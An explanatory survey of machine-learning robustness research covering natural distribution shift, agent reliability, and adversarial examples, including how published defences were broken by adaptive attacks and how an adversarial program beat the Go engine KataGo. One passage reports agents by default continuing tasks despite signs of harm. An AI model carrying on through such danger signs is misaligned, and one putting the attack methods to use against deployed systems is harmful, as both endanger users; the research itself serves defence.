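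"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted images or on adversarial examples. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames that look the same to a person. Most of the techniques gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts. Models that did unusually well on images with artificial noise, blur and fog were only slightly more likely to do unusually well on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24), and resistance to adversarial attacks was unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

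Much of the robustness research of those years therefore addressed a problem other than natural shift. Taori and colleagues did not want this to discourage work on adversarial examples, which they considered a real security problem.

Some techniques did help with particular shifts. In one test on the video frames, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the trend on average, though where a comparison was possible, they scored 8.5 points below the same networks without adversarial training. On a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories, a method that trains on heavily altered pictures scored 11.2 points above the trend.

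Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. One of the best models, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points there instead of the 8.6 expected from the trend. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than the trend. Cutting the ordinary ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation.

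### Methods designed for new domains

Taori and colleagues tested no models trained with domain generalization methods, such as invariant risk minimisation. These methods use data from several known places or styles, called domains, to prepare a model for one it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. In one dataset, for example, a model might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of the specialised methods.

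Earlier papers had reported gains for the specialised methods, but the papers differed in their datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. How the settings are chosen matters a great deal, because a researcher who picks the ones that work best on the sketches has used information that a developer facing an unknown domain would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings without such information.

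Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in ecology, medicine and other fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. A model might have to find tumours in tissue from a new hospital, identify animals photographed by a new camera or complete code from a new project. These shifts are more typical of deployment than a shift from photographs to sketches.

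One dataset contains about 524,000 satellite images in 62 categories of land use, such as shopping malls and schools. Researchers train models on images taken before 2013 and test them on images from 2016 or later. One model correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, which had far fewer training images. An average over all the images would give Africa little weight, so Koh and colleagues score models on their worst region. For product reviews, they use the accuracy at the tenth percentile of users for a similar reason.

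The specialised methods did not consistently beat ERM here either, according to a 2021 summary by the Stanford AI Lab. But WILDS can't show how often natural shifts cause trouble, because Koh and colleagues chose shifts that lower accuracy substantially. They also examined data from driving, policing and computational biology but left them out, in some cases because accuracy had not fallen much and in others because the differences had causes besides the shift.

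Specialised methods do better when a shift affects one simple cue. In ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a digit's colour predicts its label during training but is misleading in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that on a version of this dataset with 500 training images, ERM scored 69% after the shift, invariant risk minimisation 72%, and a model given only grey digits 82%. With 2,000 images, they scored 90%, 91% and 93%. The paper also suggests that shifts like those in the 2020 comparison are too subtle, and involve too many features at once, for such methods to isolate the misleading part.

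### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the trend from ImageNetV2 held more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to methods that predate deep learning, and plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy. They stretched both axes with a standard statistical transformation because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. On most shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

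| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

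Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind changed its accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but kept it on the same line. Formal bounds had given no reason to expect this regularity, which is the best defence of the field's focus on average performance. If a gain on the ordinary test reliably brings a gain on the shifted one, researchers who never think about robustness are still improving it, and having few papers on natural shift need not mean slow progress.

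However, a gap between the two accuracies remains along this line. On the 2019 ImageNet trend, a model needed about 93% accuracy on the old test to score 83% on the new one. Miller and colleagues said it was unclear whether raising ordinary accuracy was the only way, or even the best way, to raise accuracy under shift.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and each classifier has a skill *s*. If the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

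accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve that lies below it. Reversing Φ gives a quantity that is linear in *s*, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets lie on a straight line. If *σ* is 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by half a unit, a model with 90% on the old test gets about 82% on the new one, and a model with 70% gets about 57%. The better model loses fewer points although nobody has done anything to make it robust.

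This explanation assumes that the same images are hard for all the models. The assumption fails if some models rely more than others on a cue that the shift breaks, as seems to happen with tumours at a new hospital. In the WILDS tumour data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Varying the training images strongly reduced it, while training on ImageNet first did not bring the models closer to a line. A hospital picking among these models by their accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have learned almost nothing about which one would work for its own patients.

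*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. A model has to use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. Those features may do little harm on familiar data but a lot once they shift.

### Tables of data and causal predictors

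Banks, hospitals and governments mostly apply machine learning to tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. In 2023, Josh Gardner and colleagues published TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tasks of this kind in areas including health, finance and education. Models with higher ordinary accuracy again tended to be more accurate under shift. Robustness methods could narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they lowered ordinary accuracy, and no method consistently beat the standard ones.

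Gardner and colleagues also found that the gap was strongly related to how much the frequency of each answer had changed. This limits how much a developer can learn from the trend. If a lender's default rate doubles in a recession, for example, the lender faces label shift, and can often improve its predictions by estimating the new rate and adjusting the model's probabilities. Switching to a more accurate model on the trend line would not make that simpler correction.

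Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) tested an idea with more support in theory, that a model should rely only on the causes of what it predicts. Causes should still predict the outcome in a new setting, while features that are merely correlated with it may not. On 16 tasks from health, employment, education and similar fields, they sorted the available features by whether each plausibly caused the outcome. On every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, both in the original setting and under shift. Their accuracy also dropped no more under shift than that of the causal models.

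This doesn't refute the theory, which assumes that developers know and have measured all the causes. Survey data lack many causes, and a correlate such as a postcode may stand in for several of them. Dropping the postcode then discards information that is useful in another state. The theory also concerns arbitrarily bad shifts, whereas the 16 tasks contain only shifts that happened. Nastl and Hardt's result is good evidence that ordinary shifts in such data are mild enough for correlates to remain useful.

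### Whether the benchmarks contain the problem

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) drew a different conclusion from ERM's success. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argued that many benchmarks don't contain the failure that robustness methods are meant to prevent. If a shift reversed a cue that models had learned to exploit, the models that relied on it most would tend to do best before the shift and worst after it, like the model that used the background to tell cows from camels. The researchers derived conditions under which a shift can expose reliance on a spurious cue, and showed that when these conditions hold, there is no strong positive trend between accuracy before and after the shift. Most leading benchmarks show that trend.

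Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of failure that such benchmarks miss. Researchers had trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model had learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

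The argument is a sound criticism of how researchers test methods against spurious cues. But discarding every benchmark on which ERM does well and then citing the rest as proof that ERM is inadequate would be a mistake. How often natural shifts reverse an important cue is an empirical question, and the positive trend in so many datasets is evidence that they usually do not. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for data from before and after a natural upheaval, such as a pandemic, which would test this without an artificial shift.

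A second paper from 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, makes the positive trend less reassuring. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of each shifted test set where the trend reverses, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which images each one got right. They then used an optimiser to search for the set of images on which ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift were most negatively correlated. To check that they had not merely fitted noise, they tested the result on models not used in the search.

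| Shifted test data | Models trained | Largest part found with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 75% |
| Online comments, by groups mentioned | 710 | 50% |
| Tissue from a new hospital (the worse of two) | 944 | 40% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 30% |
| Animals photographed by a new camera | 2,980 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 2,804 | 6% |

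Randomly chosen images kept the positive trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the search had not simply collected hard cases. The animal photographs it selected tended to show partly hidden animals or to be taken in infrared, while those it left out included well-centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

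A correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size. Suppose a model with higher ordinary accuracy does 2 points worse than another on three quarters of the X-rays and 20 points better on the rest. It is 3.5 points better overall, and most hospitals would be right to choose it. The subsets where it does worse are more worrying if the losses are large, or if they fall on patients for whom an error is especially harmful. Developers also can't use this method to find these subsets in advance, because it needs labelled data from the new setting.

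### Predicting accuracy without labels

The trend offers one way to predict failure, which is one of the stricter tests of whether a problem is understood. Christina Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree usually follows the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate accuracy at the new hospital.

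*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for making such predictions and found that they fail when a strong spurious cue ties certain groups to certain answers. The methods did not fail when the researchers instead predicted accuracy separately for each category in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which had no such cue. In that test, the agreement method's predicted rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 with the true ones. Developers can thus often predict how well a model will perform under a mild shift, but the predictions are least reliable in the cases that worry people most.

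### What training on the web changed

In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on labelled ImageNet photographs. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the best version matched a standard network trained on ImageNet, and it beat that network by wide margins on tests with natural shifts.

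| Test | Standard network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

These gains were much larger than those Taori and colleagues had seen on most natural shifts a year earlier. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause. CLIP differed from the standard network in the amount and source of its training data, its use of language during training and testing, and its training objective, so Fang and colleagues trained models that differed in only some of these respects. For instance, they recovered the original Flickr captions for part of ImageNet and trained a CLIP-style model on the images and captions. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. The variety of the training data explained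 almost all of CLIP's gain in robustness.

If CLIP is robust because of its training data, the reason may be that the data covers more of the test conditions. Sketches, for example, are rare in ImageNet but common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing the training images that most resembled the test images, and found that CLIP kept most of its advantage. In a follow-up, they filtered by style instead and trained models only on natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings and other renditions, so a large part of CLIP's apparent generalization came from training on such styles.

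Effective robustness is also hard to interpret for such models, because it is measured against a trend based on ImageNet as the familiar data. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) recalculated it using each model's accuracy on its own kind of training data as well as on ImageNet, and much of the advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. CLIP still works for a user who wants to classify sketches, but the finding matters a great deal for predicting how a model will cope with images that are rare on the web as well as in ImageNet, such as those from a new type of medical scanner.

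The same difficulty affects tests of domain generalization, because most researchers now start from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warns that pretraining can leak information about the test domain. Many of the usual datasets are too small to train a model from scratch, so Yu suggests starting from models pretrained without labels, which seem to leak less. Other researchers divided the test images by how well the pretrained model matched each image with the name of its category. Domain generalization methods did very well on the well-matched images, sometimes better than a model trained on the test domain itself, but they all did poorly on the rest, where the newest methods were no better than older ones.

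Further training can also make a model less robust. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. In 2021, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that takes little compute, which is to average the weights of the original model with those of the version trained further on ImageNet. Accuracy under shift was 4 to 6 points higher than with the best earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

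### Language models and agents

It is harder to tell whether a test is familiar to a language model, because developers rarely disclose what they trained on. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment for arithmetic. They had people write about 1,200 new school problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test whose questions had been on the web for years. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and those most likely to reproduce the old questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost very little. Either they had learned the skill well enough to apply it to new problems, or they had seen so many similar problems that the new ones differed little from those they had seen.

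More recent models act as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined whether agents' reliability had improved as fast as their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, renamed and reordered the data that the tools returned, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

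They divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated attempts give the same result
- robustness to changes in wording, data formats and tools
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often and how badly it breaks rules

They combined the first three into an overall score and reported safety separately, so that an average would not hide rare disasters. Over the two years, accuracy rose a great deal, but the overall score rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the general tasks.

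The formula for consistency explains part of this. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Two agents can therefore both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds on four out of five attempts at every task, its consistency is 0.36. A company can give the first agent the eight tasks it does well, but the company has to check everything the second agent does.

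The formula also gives a consistency score of 1 to an agent that always fails. If the agent improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score drops to 0, though few users would consider it worse. Consistency that stays flat while accuracy rises is therefore partly to be expected when agents are learning to do tasks they previously could not do at all. High success on every task forces the score up, so the more troubling result, low consistency as success rates approach 100%, is impossible under this formula.

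The results on robustness, the part closest to distribution shift, support the claim of stagnation least. Most models coped so well with failing tools and altered data formats that there was little room to improve. Many still had trouble with reworded requests, and the newest models showed modest gains. Rabanser and colleagues note that their alterations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Renaming a column is also a much milder shift than using a model in a new hospital.

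Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success, but on the general tasks their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than before. Users need that distinction to decide what to check. Some of the apparent overconfidence in customer service came from the benchmark. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, and removing those tasks made nearly all the agents look better calibrated, because the answer key had marked some confident, correct work as wrong.

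Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those on sale in December 2026. The study is good evidence that, up to mid-2026, higher accuracy did not automatically bring equal gains in every part of reliability, but it can't show whether the same is true of the latest agents.

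### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

If some shifts are unavoidable, an agent could try to notice them and act cautiously, as Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, has worked with several colleagues on both detecting shifts and responding cautiously. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase in the way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase is acceptable, so it has to ask. He thinks researchers have thoroughly studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs for images, but much less so for agents, whose mistakes may be irreversible.

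Detecting distribution shift proved difficult even in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so an agent may learn to run to the wall and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues (2024) let such an agent hand control to an expert when it seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation. Sophisticated detection methods did not reliably identify the levels where the coin had moved, perhaps because moving the coin hardly changes the screen and these methods look for unusual inputs. A cruder rule worked better: the agent asked for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. That rule would not help if an agent did harm quickly.

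Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, which is unacceptable if one of the options is fatal. Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2025) studied what an agent could achieve by asking an expert for help when any mistake might be catastrophic. They proved that in general the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. They also found that it can do better if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones and the expert's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Its performance then approaches the expert's, while the fraction of the time it asks for help falls towards zero. The first condition is an assumption about how new situations relate to old ones, and every guarantee under shift requires an assumption of this kind.

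Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Trinh (2025) examined the probabilities that language models assign to the options in multiple-choice questions, and found that they give some indication of when a model is likely to be wrong. Before companies train a model to be a helpful assistant, these probabilities match its success rate fairly well. That further training makes the model overconfident, but answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right. A developer can therefore use labelled questions to choose a probability threshold below which the model should abstain. The threshold may be wrong if the questions the model receives in use differ from the labelled ones.

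Vamshi Bonagiri and colleagues, again including Plaut (2025), tried telling agents that they could quit, using 12 language models on simulated tasks with potentially harmful outcomes. By default, the models tended to continue even when there were signs of danger. Adding an instruction to quit whenever they could not rule out harmful consequences raised the average safety score by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. This is a large benefit from a few sentences of instruction, but the tasks were chosen for their risks. In everyday work, where most unfamiliar situations are harmless, quitting as readily could reduce helpfulness more.

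## What research on adversarial examples has achieved

Adversarial examples are a good test of whether sustained effort solves a robustness problem. Researchers have written well over ten thousand papers about them, and the standard task is easy to state. A model must classify a small photograph correctly even after someone has changed it slightly. The best model on the usual test still gets about a quarter of the changed photographs wrong. Models improved quickly until about 2020 and slowly after that. Many other published defences turned out not to work.

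### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is still adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem inside another. The developer chooses the model *f* so as to

minimise, over *f*, the average over examples (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum, over *δ* in *S*, of *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

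Here *δ* is the change an attacker makes to the input, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the most damaging change to each input, and the developer solves the minimum. If *S* contains only "no change", the formula reduces to ERM. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

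One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs with their labels, and give each a small random change within the limit.
2. For each colour value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every colour value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss. If this takes a value more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to the limit.
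4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each photograph has had seven moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels.

Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image, so it must stay between 92 and 108, and the random change moves it to 103. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, the next moves take it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the algorithm cuts back to 108. Seven moves can take a value almost from one end of its range to the other.

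The search in steps 2 to 4 may miss the most damaging change. To see how often, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a few photographs. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that much worse changes are rare or very hard to find this way. Step 5 relies on a theorem by John Danskin, which implies that for smooth functions, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the worst altered photograph also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not perfectly smooth and the search is not exact, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

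Training needs seven small moves because a single large one gave no resistance to the stronger attack. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that could learn from ordinary photographs gave the same answer to every photograph when trained against the stronger attack.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any measurement gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. In 2020 Francesco Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a model, the organisers lower that model's score. The table shows some RobustBench results for CIFAR-10.

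| Year | Approach | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without human labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Much larger network, better-tuned training | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

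Every row after the first uses adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues originally reported 45.8%, so their result has largely survived years of better attacks. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points from 2017 to 2020, but only by 8 from 2020 to 2024. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Nicholas Carlini said the trend in 2020 had made him optimistic, since extending it would have given about 90% by the time he spoke, but progress had levelled off. The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026).

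Accuracy on ordinary images has risen along with robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them has eased, but robust models still make more errors on ordinary images than other models do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with models that had standard training. On ordinary images, the robust models scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than standard models of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.7%, while the best standard model scored 99.5%, so the robust models made more than twelve times as many errors. Some of that difference comes from network design rather than adversarial training.

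Developers can choose how much accuracy on ordinary photographs to give up for robustness. One system on the leaderboard, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, gets 95.2% of ordinary photographs right and has a robust accuracy of 69.7%.

Even AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, can overestimate robustness. Applying a method called MeanSparse to the 2024 model raised its AutoAttack score from 73.7% to 75.3%. Bunzel ranks models by that score, and so treats the modified model as the most robust. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the modified model's robust accuracy to 73.1%, which puts it second on RobustBench.

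A verified defence avoids this problem because its developers prove that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on a given image. The proof holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, but verified models are less accurate. One on the leaderboard, from 2020, is provably right on 32.2% of the test images under attack, but is right on only 44.7% of ordinary photographs.

### How well people do on the same images

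A score of 73.7% looks poor if people would score 100%, but they apparently would not. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images, the formula is

loss = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ + *E*

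where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and *D* the number of training images. The other letters are constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*. They calculated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation developers used.

To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people also got right the 7,371 images the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit.

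Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and a change much too small to turn one into another can still make a blurry horse unrecognisable. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues' finding that photographs with different labels are far apart therefore doesn't guarantee that a perfect classifier is possible.

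Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain why nobody can reach 100%, but the gap stays at about 17 points, so they don't explain why the model does worse than people. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people who worked on the project. It also doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

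Closing the gap with more computation alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human-level robustness on a dataset of ten categories would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation their best model needed. This evidence suggests that the remedy is partly known but requires far too much computation, and that progress depends on finding more efficient methods.

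### Why published defences kept failing

Many defences raised measured accuracy under attack without making models more robust. Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding sudden jumps or randomness to the network's calculations. The standard attack then fails, but the changes that cause misclassification still exist, and an attacker can find them in another way.

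In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner found this fault in most of the ICLR 2018 defences they examined. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two that held up. The researchers recommended that every evaluation end with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They compared this to scoring a model on test data. A defence that resists only the attacks its inventors had in mind is like a model that has only fitted its training examples.

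Research on adversarial examples also showed that averaging accuracy across attacks can hide a failure. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% under each attack, so its average accuracy is also 50%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, so the model's true robust accuracy is zero.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 more defences from leading conferences. By then, nearly everyone who proposed a defence tried adaptive attacks on it, but all 13 defences still failed.

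| Year | Defences examined | Broken | Share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples | 10 | Close to zero |
| 2018 | 9 defences from ICLR | 6 completely, 1 partly | About one third |
| 2020 | 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 13 | Nearly all |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the result what share of all defences would fail. But they reported on every defence they chose, and in all but one case the inventors agreed that the attacks worked. Inventors had often tested their defences with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Most of the defended models ended up no more robust than undefended ones.

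One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest numbers in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to a photograph cause large jumps in the output. RobustBench lists it at 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a more persistent attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a different version to 0.16% with their attack.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) worried most that defences were failing in the same way as two years earlier. Some papers argued at length that their defences avoided the known fault when they did not. He offered three explanations. Evaluating a defence properly is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each leading conference received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for each to have an expert reviewer. Finally, a researcher who has spent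 six months on a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because journals and conferences rarely publish negative results.

In his talk to safety researchers, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published at a top security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary photographs correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested the attack was moving the images in the wrong direction. He reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

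These failures are hard to blame on ignorance of the cause. The field knew how to test its defences, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked. But authors and reviewers often lacked the skill or incentive to run the tests.

### Whether researchers studied the right threat

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether the standard problem had much to do with security. Papers on adversarial examples often cited security as their motivation, but seldom described an attacker who would have to keep changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or draw on it, as long as viewers still recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues wanted papers that claimed a security benefit to describe what a real attacker could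 do and would want.

Small changes are convenient to study because researchers can limit their size precisely and score the results automatically. Resisting them is also necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness against an attacker who can do more. Security was never the only reason to study them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often make a model that outperforms people do no better than random guessing, which suggests that models and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. This is a good scientific reason to study small changes, but it doesn't mean that a higher RobustBench score makes a product safer. Taori and colleagues found, for example, that resistance to such attacks was unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2.

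In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that unrealistic assumptions about threats have stalled work on defences. Attackers in academic papers usually have full access to the model and unlimited attempts, while the defender may only change the model or filter its inputs. All 31 such defences in a well-known IBM software library do one or the other. A real company can also limit access, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts.

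They examined a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even in the harder version of the attack, the attacker knew 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests. Anyone who could get that much information would probably be on the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

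Eykholt and colleagues blame reviewers for demanding nearly perfect defences while accepting implausible attacks. Carlini complained that reviewers accepted too many broken defences. Both can be right, since demanding near-perfect defences rewards papers that overclaim. Carlini also said that conferences rejected good papers on defences against more limited attackers, and wanted conferences to accept more of them. But assuming that attackers have full access is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and attack in private.

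### Superhuman Go programs

Adversarial examples can persist even in systems that outperform humans. The board game Go was a favourable place to look for a robust system, because programs learn it by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how Tony Wang and colleagues, in 2022, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. They used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo, and their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

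The attacking program was weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the ring. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the same strategy without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. The strategy also worked against other Go programs.

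Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024, and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the known attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them | 81% |
| Researchers replaced the type of neural network | 78% |

Some defended programs could beat the original attacker, but none withstood a new one. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring strategy. The programs had learned to handle particular versions of it without learning to evaluate rings in general. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so these results weaken the argument that greater capability will bring robustness by itself.

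### Language models

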